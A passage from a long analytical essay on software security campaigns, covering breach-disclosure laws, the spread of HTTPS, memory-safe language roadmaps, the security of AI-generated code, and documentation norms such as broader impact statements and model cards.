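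Security researchers were also concerned about the reporting duty, because a company may have to tell the authorities about a flaw before it has a fix, and a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to spies and criminals. The Act lets authorities delay sharing a report in some circumstances. Whether that is enough depends on how well the authorities protect the reports, which outsiders can't easily check.

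### Laws that make companies admit to breaches

Breach-notification laws have a longer record, and researchers have measured their effect on harm. California's law, which took effect in 2003, made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Most other US states followed at different times over the next few years, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted a law with states that hadn't yet.

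*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used identity theft reports made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

The true effect could be larger. A breach notice may prompt people to check their bank statements and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective. The laws also helped people in other states. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 Californians of a breach, as the law required, and then, after a public outcry, more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Comparing states can't detect a benefit they share, which is the same problem as with disclosure policies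 at American shops.

The study doesn't show, however, that companies wrote better software. They may have protected data more carefully to avoid sending an embarrassing letter, but their customers may also have used the letters to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. States that acted early may have been taking other measures against identity theft at the same time. The 6.1% reduction is also modest for laws that covered most of the country. The laws required companies to disclose failures but let them decide what to do about the causes.

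### Rules that a tester can check

A ban on shared default passwords applies to the product itself, so a tester can buy two routers and find out in minutes whether the manufacturer complied, without relying on the company's claims. The US attestation rule required a statement about work done inside the company, and a tester couldn't tell from the finished software whether that statement was true.

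Checkable rules are also easier for honest companies to follow. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the British requirements were mostly straightforward, apart from setting an update period. They had more trouble with the statement of compliance, which must accompany each product, because they were unsure what it should contain and what form it should take. Of 31 manufacturers, 21 had obtained legal advice, which leaves less money for engineers if it is paid for from the security budget.

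A security measure can be easy to check but do little by itself to protect customers. Anyone can see a disclosure policy on a company's website, but customers are safer only if someone reports a flaw, the company fixes it and the fix reaches their device. Lawmakers could address this more directly by setting a maximum time for fixing serious flaws, though companies would then have a reason to dispute which flaws are serious. Removing a default password protects customers much more directly, because the password is itself the flaw.

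Most vulnerabilities are hard to prohibit with such a simple rule. A law can forbid a known password, and perhaps an outdated library, but to enforce a ban on missing permission checks, testers would need to know who should see what in every product. For such flaws, regulators have to rely partly on a company's records of how it designed and tested the product. These records are more useful if inspectors compare some of them with the code, as OPSS compared the glassmakers' paperwork with what it found in their factories. A company that expects an inspection also has a reason to do the work before it signs the form.

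## Can campaigns work indirectly, by winning new defaults and rules?

The best defence of awareness campaigns is that they can succeed without persuading most engineers, if they persuade the few people who set defaults, budgets and rules. App stores, compilers and inspectors can get developers to act where advice fails, but someone first has to decide to use them for that. Gates's 2002 memo mattered because he could stop work on Windows, and Britain's code of practice led to a law.

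If campaigns work indirectly, by winning new defaults and rules, then testing engineers' knowledge or code underestimates their effect, because the benefit comes years later through someone else's decision. This claim is hard to refute, since advocates can credit a campaign with almost any default that follows it. Web encryption is a good test because researchers measured how it spread.

### One letter to Google

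When a browser loads a page over HTTP, anyone who controls the network, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the right site.

In 2008 Google let Gmail users choose to read their mail over HTTPS. The next year, a group of security and privacy researchers asked Google to make HTTPS the default. EFF, a digital rights group that supported them, cited a study of calendar software in which about 80% of users kept the default access settings, whether strict or permissive. According to Internet News' *Google's E-Mail, Cloud Security Criticized*, the researchers considered Hotmail, Yahoo Mail, Facebook and MySpace equally at fault, but wrote only to Google because it could set the standard. Google replied that cost wasn't the obstacle and that it wanted to test the effect on users.

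Google turned HTTPS on by default for all Gmail users in January 2010. In *Default https access for Gmail*, Schillace (2010) wrote that the company had spent months weighing security against speed. eWeek reported that Google had also just disclosed attempts to break into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The letter may have prompted Google to study the change, and the attacks may have hurried its decision, but we can't tell whether Google would have acted without either.

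In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let people take over the Facebook accounts of others on the same Wi-Fi with a couple of clicks. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later and made it the default in 2013. In June of that year, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, reports that organised efforts to promote HTTPS began after surveillance and tampering became public, and that many large sites switched in response.

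Those few switches moved a large share of web traffic to HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS already carried 30–45% of page loads in Chrome by 2015. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of an internet provider's traffic, found that only about 13% of domains used HTTPS even partly in June 2016. Twenty domains accounted for around 85% of the encrypted data, and Google and Facebook alone for around 65%.

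A handful of companies had encrypted a large part of people's browsing while most website owners had done nothing. This is the best evidence that campaigns can work indirectly, although it doesn't show how much advocates influenced the companies' decision. Google and Facebook also had commercial reasons to reassure their users after each scandal.

### Free certificates

Small sites faced a different obstacle. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Installing a certificate often took an administrator over an hour, and about 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

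Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work of getting them. The website's owner installs a program that requests a certificate, receives a random string, and puts the string at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that address to confirm that the requester controls the site. The program then installs the certificate and renews it automatically.

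Advocates had a direct part in this. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, describes how a group from EFF and the University of Michigan joined forces with a team at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in May 2013. The first Snowden stories came out a month later, so they can't explain why the project began, though they may have helped it find sponsors.

Many website owners got HTTPS without having to choose it or know what a certificate was. About 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on HTTPS for every customer.

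By January 2019, Let's Encrypt covered 58% of the site names that answered over HTTPS. But most of those sites were small, so its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The share of page loads over HTTPS had risen by about 40 percentage points since Let's Encrypt launched, so sites with other certificates must account for most of that increase.

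### Which step moved the curve?

The first figure in this table is from ISRG (2019), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. The next two are from Sophos' *Let’s Encrypt issues one billionth free certificate* and Duo's *Google Marks Popular Sites as Not Secure for Using HTTP*. The 2025 figure is from ISRG's *10 years* (2025), which gives a lower starting point of under 30%.

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS worldwide | Recent change |
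|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39% | Let's Encrypt opens to the public |
| June 2017 | 58% | Chrome and Firefox have begun warning about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords |
| July 2018 | 73% | Chrome labels all HTTP pages "Not secure" |
| Early 2020 | 81% | |
| 2025 | about 80% | |

The share grew by about one percentage point a month until mid-2018 and then more slowly, so most of the growth came before Chrome labelled every HTTP page. But Google had announced its plan for the label nearly two years earlier, in September 2016, and some of that growth may have come from website owners preparing for it.

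The first, narrower warning is easier to assess. In January 2017, Chrome began marking HTTP pages as "Not secure" if they had fields for passwords or credit cards. *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (Schechter, 2017) reports that by late April, the share of desktop page visits that went to such pages had fallen by 23%. Unencrypted browsing was already declining, but the figures in the table imply a fall of only about 6% in three months. The warning probably caused much of the difference, but we can't be sure without a comparison group, because sites that handle passwords had the most reason to switch anyway.

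Counts of websites support the same conclusion. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular and recorded how many lacked HTTPS.

| Period | Sites without HTTPS at the start | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 | 48,511 | 14% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 38% |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 20,362 | 32% |

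The fall became much steeper once the warnings had started. If free certificates had been enough, we would expect a large fall earlier, in 2016, their first full year. The largest sites show a similar pattern. Google (2018) reported that the number of top-100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017, and then to 81 in the following year.

Free certificates also needed time to spread through hosting companies, which could explain some of the delay. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms for the growth among small sites, and public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS for the growth among large ones. Most likely, the measures reinforced each other, because a warning gives a website owner a reason to switch and a free certificate makes switching easy. Browser makers would also have found it harder to put warnings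 on millions of small sites while a certificate cost $178.

Google had given sites a gentler incentive in August 2014, when it began ranking encrypted pages slightly higher in its search results. Nobody has separated the effect of that change from the effects of the others.

### From a label to a default

Growth in HTTPS stopped around 2020, at 95–99% of page loads in Chrome. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to get. But some public sites also still used HTTP, despite years of guides, rankings and labels. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the organisations responsible, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

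DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people may not notice the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Since 2022, Chrome had offered a stricter setting that asks for permission before opening a public HTTP site. In 2026, Google turned it on for more than a billion users with enhanced protection, and for everyone else in October.

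Google could do this because HTTPS was already common. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. In 2015, when most page loads were unencrypted, people would have seen the warning constantly and probably learned to click through it. Before the change, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. This was also an awareness campaign, but it had few recipients and a deadline.

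Browser makers can now set rules for almost the whole web. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common type of cryptographic key. Affected websites have just over three months to replace their certificates, or visitors will see a full-page warning. An advocate who persuades the Chrome team to adopt an idea, good or bad, can therefore change more websites in a few months than a decade of talks to website owners would.

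### The campaign for memory-safe languages

The campaign for memory safety also targets people with authority. Lord, who was a senior adviser at CISA, writes in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products* that software engineers have known about the danger of memory safety flaws for over half a century. CISA concluded that executives had to act.

In December 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, a guide for executives and technical experts (CISA, 2023). It asks manufacturers to publish a roadmap for eliminating memory-safety flaws. It also urges executives to publicly name the senior staff responsible and help them shift resources. This advice is sensible because developers often can't set aside time for security themselves.

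A roadmap was supposed to include phases with dates and outcomes, a date for using memory-safe languages in new systems, training for developers, and a plan for outside code, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*. TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* reports that CISA and the FBI later asked manufacturers with products in memory-unsafe languages to have a roadmap by 1 January 2026.

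No law backed the deadline. In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) was still encouraging organisations to support the change. *CISA Secure by Design 2026*, a set of notes on the programme, says that CISA keeps no central list of who published a roadmap in time, so we don't know how many manufacturers complied.

The best-known adoptions of safe languages don't show whether campaigns can change defaults. Android's move to these languages, which sharply reduced its memory-safety flaws, began around 2019, and the Linux kernel accepted its first Rust code in 2022, both before the guide. Earlier warnings from researchers may have influenced these decisions, but the companies' own records of costly flaws did too. Later, in October 2025, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, made a Rust rewrite of `sudo` its default. This command runs programs with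 administrator rights, and Ubuntu's users got the safer version without having to choose a language.

Researchers could measure the campaign's reach with little effort by searching company websites for a roadmap with dates, much as Copper Horse does for disclosure policies. They could compare companies that signed the Secure by Design pledge with similar ones that didn't, then check whether the companies' new open-source code is in the promised language. A roadmap doesn't protect anyone by itself, and a company could publish one mainly to satisfy a customer.

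Even a well-run campaign for memory-safe languages such as Rust would probably move more slowly than the one for HTTPS. A website owner could install a free certificate in minutes without changing the rest of the site. A manufacturer that adopts Rust has to train or hire developers, adapt its tools and connect the new code to the old. Customers also can't see which language a product uses, and nothing warns them about C the way browsers warn about sites without HTTPS.

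### The campaigns that failed

HTTPS succeeded, so judging by it alone would overstate how often campaigns win new defaults. A fair test would list every campaign that was seeking a new security default in, say, 2010, and count how many succeeded. Nobody seems to have done this, so we don't know the success rate.

The history of HTTPS itself includes some failures. DANE, a rival way for browsers to verify websites, became a published standard in 2012. Aas and colleagues report that no major browser supports it and almost no servers use it. Websites and browser makers each had nothing to gain from adopting DANE until the other did. Peter Eckersley of EFF proposed another scheme, Sovereign Keys, in 2011, and it stalled for the same reason. Eckersley then pursued the same cause with many of the same allies when he helped found Let's Encrypt, which succeeded with a different design. Its certificates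 worked in existing browsers from the start.

Some of the persuasion also came from crises. Advocates can't control when those happen, but they can have a workable proposal ready. When the attacks on activists became news, the researchers had already asked for encrypted Gmail and Google had already tested it. If encryption had still made Gmail unbearably slow, the response might have been only advice to choose better passwords.

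### Whom to address

For HTTPS, the most useful people to persuade were those whose decisions applied to other people's websites or browsing. One letter to Google concerned every Gmail user, and a hosting company could encrypt millions of sites with one decision. Website owners mattered too, but they responded mainly once switching was free and staying on HTTP had visible drawbacks.

CISA's memory-safety campaign might achieve more by focusing less on executives and more on the maintainers of widely used components, as with `sudo`, and on large buyers, who can refuse products from vendors without a credible memory-safety plan. Each executive controls only one company's products, so CISA would have to persuade thousands of them. Inside a company, the person to convince is whoever chooses the language for new components, since Android's results suggest that most of the old code can stay.

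There is still a case for talking to ordinary engineers, because a broad campaign may reach a few people who go on to build the tool everyone else needs. Let's Encrypt's founders included engineers at Mozilla, and nobody could have picked them out in advance as the people who would make certificates free. But a broad campaign is an inefficient way to find such people if its organisers already know which default they want and who controls it.

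## Does developer awareness still matter when AI writes the code?

Many engineers no longer write most of their code themselves. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, a coding agent (an AI system that can edit files and run programs) writes it, and the developer reviews the result. In September 2026, agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). They count proposed changes rather than lines of code and leave out agents that GitHub couldn't detect.

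AI writes a larger share of the code at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Open-source projects have moved more slowly. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories and found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025.

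Most of the experiments on prompting and training studied people who made each security decision themselves. A student in Bonn had to think of hashing the passwords, choose a hash function and set the number of repetitions. A developer using an AI agent may just ask for a registration page and look over the result, much like the client who hired the freelancers. Awareness can still affect what the developer asks for and which problems they catch in review, but the model now makes most of the choices in between.

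### How often is AI-written code insecure?

Early AI coding assistants often wrote insecure code. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for tasks chosen to invite security mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of programs from seven models, but the models included old ones such as GPT-4o.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven companies, including several released in 2026. Each model attempted 119 short programming tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. Every task involved a security risk, but the instructions didn't mention security. The researchers ran each program first on ordinary input, to see whether it worked, and then on an attack.

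The companies' newest flagship models wrote programs that worked but were insecure between 13% and 28% of the time. The figures for older models in this table come from the differences the study reports.

| Company | 2024 model | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: about 30% | GPT-5: about 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: about 30% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 28% |

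Google's models improved more than the table suggests, because only 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, compared with 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 45% to 30%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary code, most of which involves less risk than the benchmark's tasks. The researchers also tested the models without the tools that let an agent check and correct its work. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 AI-written files from public GitHub projects and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them (cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, 2026).

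The security firm Veracode found less progress. It tracked more than 100 models for a year, and the share of their code that passed its security tests stayed at 56% (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The overall figure could also stay flat while the best models improve.

Some flaws hardly improved in any family. One is log injection, which affects programs that keep a record of events, one per line. Suppose a visitor sends the word "hello", then a line break and some invented text. A program that copies the message unchanged would record:

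```
Received: hello
Administrator logged in
```

If a program logs user input without first removing line breaks, an attacker can add a fake entry to the log, such as a login that never happened. Nearly all the working programs the models wrote left the line breaks in.

For another flaw, the result depended mostly on the programming language. Websites often give visitors a signed token and later check the signature to detect forgeries. Secure code accepts only one signing method. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs failed to do this, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the Python library, which won't read a token unless the code names the method. The models may also have learned from better Python examples, but the programs that the researchers inspected support the library explanation. A safe default in a library evidently protects code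 written by a model much as it protects code written by a person.

### Do developers with an assistant write safer code?

A benchmark of models can't show whether people would have done better. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared freelancers with and without AI. The team includes Naiakshina, who worked on the password studies. The 159 participants each built a small Python website where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. One group of 53 used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working websites for five kinds of flaw.

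| Share of websites with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Missing checks on input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

The differences in average score could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from Gemini. The groups may also have differed by the end, because the researchers excluded 30 people for using the wrong tools and only 41 of the 53 people with free Gemini delivered a working site.

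Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience. About five more years of experience was associated with 43% higher odds of avoiding each flaw according to the paper's text, and 23% according to one of its tables. But their analysis didn't test whether experience mattered less for people who used Gemini, as we would expect if Gemini were replacing it. Participants with some security experience did no better than those with none, averaging 1.95 points compared with 2.20.

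The general request for security did not prevent obvious gaps in any of the three groups. Nearly every site allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send unwanted commands, such as deleting all their links. Insecure password storage and SQL injection are better known, and most people avoided them even without AI.

### Reminding a model about security

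Asking people for security greatly increased the share who stored passwords securely. Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't ask the models for secure code, but their results suggest that doing so could help. When they allowed 50 attempts per task instead of one, fewer tasks in every family ended with a working solution but no secure one. So the models can often produce secure code but don't do so reliably, much like the freelancer who hashed the passwords in ten minutes once the client asked.

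Experiments on older models found that asking for secure code helps. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Tony and colleagues tried different kinds of instruction on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the resulting code had fewer weaknesses than code from a plain request. Bruni and colleagues also found large reductions, but these varied between models and tasks.

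A specific reminder, such as "remove line breaks before writing to the log", should work better than "make this secure" because it includes the fix. According to the same summary, Zhao and colleagues prevented over 65% of vulnerabilities with a method that used MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. None of the 2026 experiments described here directly compares general and specific reminders, so the size of the difference in current models is uncertain. Someone also has to know about the flaw before they can write a specific reminder.

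Reminders could also break programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that methods for getting models to write secure code often sacrifice some functionality, and that a program that does nothing has no security flaws. Researchers therefore have to measure both security and functionality.

| Out of 100 programs | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Work and are secure | 65 | 68 |
| Work but are insecure | 25 | 12 |
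| Don't work | 10 | 20 |

The reminder halves the number of insecure programs but gives the developer only three more programs that are fit to use. The benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used also has a version of its instructions with a request for secure code. Researchers could run both versions on current models, add a third that names the flaw, and count how many programs still work.

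### What developers ask for

Developers rarely give such reminders on their own. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each chose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug. None mentioned security in their first instruction to the model, although they had just discussed it. One passage in the paper, however, gives the number who didn't mention it as 12 of the 14.

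Only two participants caught flaws that the task description hadn't pointed out. One was adding a way for users to update their profiles. Gemini's code took the user's ID number from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different number. She noticed this immediately, although she had at most two years' professional experience. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

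Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants have led developers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. Some participants described this change in themselves, including one who said, "I become lazy with AI tools". But the study had no group working without AI, and leaving security out isn't new, since the students in Bonn who weren't asked for security did it too. The sample was also small, and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same code at work.

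If security now depends more on review, that is a concern, because reviewers often miss flaws unless someone tells them to look, as Braz and colleagues found. Agents may also give reviewers more to check. Rojas reports that 87% of the pull requests started by agents changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

### Training people to write better requests

Kharma and colleagues tested whether training could change what developers ask AI for. Twelve developers, six junior and six senior, each used GPT-5.2 to build part of a user-management system in Java. They then learned about common security problems and how to write structured instructions covering matters such as access permissions and error handling, and used the same model to build a different part of the system. Half the developers built the two parts in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty can't easily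 explain the results.

Two of the researchers reviewed the code and gave each weakness 1 to 4 points for severity. The total fell 38.2%, from 432 points before training to 267 after. The number of weaknesses fell from 162 to 111, and the number of critical ones from 24 to 5. Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the model and the starter code. The reviewers had also helped design the study, which could have influenced their judgements. The structured instructions asked the model for security, so the developers' new knowledge may have mattered less than the reminder. A second group could have done both tasks with only a one-line request for security before the second task. If that group had improved as much, the longer training would have added little.

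The pattern of improvement is still encouraging because weaknesses in authorisation, which concerns what each user may see or do, fell from 30 to 14, and safe libraries and scanners handle these flaws worst. A developer who has learned to think about access can tell the model that only a patient's own doctor may open that patient's file. Weaknesses in cryptography and the handling of secrets barely changed, from 16 to 15, and protection against abuse, such as limits on repeated requests, did not improve. Kharma and colleagues suggest that these depend more on the framework's defaults.

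### Where the default sits now

The company that trains the model, the team that configures the coding tool, and whoever controls what gets merged can all set defaults, so individual developers don't have to write the reminder each time.

Training determines what a model writes when nobody mentions security. OpenAI's newest flagship produced no cross-site scripting flaws in the benchmark, and developers benefit from that even if they have never heard of the flaw. But training offers no guarantee like the one Rust's compiler provides, and a new version can be less secure than the old one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, did worse than its predecessor on most of the 16 kinds of flaw that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined in detail. They advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, and AI companies to publish results for each kind of flaw.

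Many coding tools also read a file of standing instructions before starting work. A company's security expert could use it to require an approved database library or a particular way of checking permissions. Every request would then include the expert's guidance, without relying on busy developers to notice a reminder. But the model may not follow the instructions consistently. A participant in the study by Bappy and colleagues found that the assistant mixed old and new instructions during a long conversation. Google's compiler rules are more dependable because they reject a forbidden operation whether a person or a model wrote it.

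Automatic review can catch some of what remains. At Anthropic, Claude checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes into the codebase. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That figure covers all kinds of bugs, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises. According to Plushcap (2026), GitHub's coding agent also reviews its own changes and scans them for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords.

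Developers ignored earlier tools partly because they had no time to investigate each warning. An agent can do so straight away, so false alarms should matter less. But a reviewing model may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. Nearly all the models tested by Santos de Moura and colleagues failed to prevent log injection, so using a second company's model might not help with that flaw. However, Khoury and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT often wrote insecure programs even though it could recognise and explain vulnerabilities when asked, so review by the same model may still be useful.

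When AI writes the code, developer awareness matters most for the few people who write the model's standing instructions and choose the checks on its code. Other developers still need to understand what their own program should allow, because general instructions can't specify which employees may see which records.

### When AI also finds the flaws

AI models also find vulnerabilities in existing software. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones in important systems within a few weeks, and that developers now struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes an open-source agent from GitHub that anyone, including independent developers, can run on their own app.

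The surge in CVE entries during 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the quality of AI-written code. AI tools search for vulnerabilities in old code written by people as well as new code written by models, so the total could have risen sharply even if the AI-written code had none.

The amount of code has also grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that volume, the number of new flaws would stay the same only if vulnerability density fell by 87.5%. But much of the extra code may never reach customers. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 firms in which agents greatly increased the code developers produced but not the software companies shipped.

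The same tools could make randomised trials of training much easier to run. One AI scanner could search every team's code with the same settings and budget. If it found more flaws per developer than human testers do, a smaller trial could detect a difference. Researchers would first need to plant known flaws in samples of each team's code, because a scanner better at finding mistakes typical of one model could make the teams using that model look less careful.

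## Have norms, templates and defaults changed how AI models are shared?

AI developers publish research papers and trained models as well as ordinary code. To make sharing them safer, a major conference asked authors to discuss the harm their work might do, a website for sharing models gave developers a template for describing them, and toolmakers changed the file format their tools use to save models. The clearest change in what developers release came with the new file format.

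### A required paragraph about consequences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. It was supposed to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors who foresaw no consequences could say so.

The conference organisers were unclear about whether a broader impact statement could affect a paper's acceptance. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the organisers wrote on one page that reviewers couldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but on another that reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions left the statement out, although accepted papers had to add it before publication.

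In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in 185 papers (10%), some by writing only "Not applicable". This happened in a quarter of the theory papers, compared with 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

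Almost everyone complied, but a short paragraph was enough to do so. The statements were also more positive than negative, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude, because a phrase like "we foresee no negative effects" adds to the second count. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that some discussed only benefits, while others named a field the work might affect without explaining how. Some authors took the task seriously, including a team that worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, in which respondents saw the statement as a burden, though most had spent less than two hours on it.

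Neither study shows whether the requirement changed anyone's research. Authors probably wrote most of these statements after finishing their experiments, when it was too late to choose a safer project. If a researcher abandoned a dangerous project because of the requirement, the accepted papers would not include a statement about it.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The 2022 version had 18 items, according to *ReviewerGPT?* (2023). *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the 2024 version, which also included questions on whether readers had enough information to repeat the main experiments and whether the work followed the conference's code of ethics.

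Before review, the organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist, according to the instructions printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors answer each question with yes, no or "NA" and add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

The mandate requires authors to answer the questions, but it doesn't require them to do safer research. It probably works best for questions a reviewer can check, such as whether the authors have described their experiments fully. An author can truthfully say they discussed negative effects after writing one vague sentence about them. As with the ACM's code of ethics, we have no good evidence that the questions change what people decide to do.

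### Model cards

A model card is a document that explains what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, encourages developers to publish a card with each model and offers guidelines and a tool for writing one.

The most detailed study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered every model on the site in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) repeated the basic count on a much larger collection. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined only the most popular models.

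| Date | Models examined | Share with a card | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | All 74,970 on the site | 43% | 17% of cards had a section on limitations |
| 2025 | The whole site, nearly 2 million | 67% | Half the cards had fewer than about 240 words |
| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | 75% of models had safety-specific fields |

The text of the first study gives 44.2% for 2022, but its own counts work out at 42.8%.

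Model cards have become more common, and popular models nearly always have one. As early as 2022, models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But many developers left out the sections that matter most for safety. In Liang and colleagues' sample, 74% of cards described training, but only 15% had a section on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% of cards covered evaluation and 39% covered limitations.

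Developers already have the training details when they publish a model, but to describe its limitations, they have to look for failures and then tell potential users about them. Hugging Face's research found that developers considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) concluded that documentation on the site either didn't meet users' needs or lacked adequate enforcement.

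The section on environmental impact was even rarer, at 2% of cards, but it and the training section were the only two that became more common over time. The share of cards with the other sections was falling. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 contained standard text that a model-building tool had apparently inserted by default.

More recent samples look better, but they are small. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation results, while roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular models had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. With only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could be from about 41% to 87%. That share also isn't comparable with the 17% from 2022, which covered only limitations and included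 obscure models.

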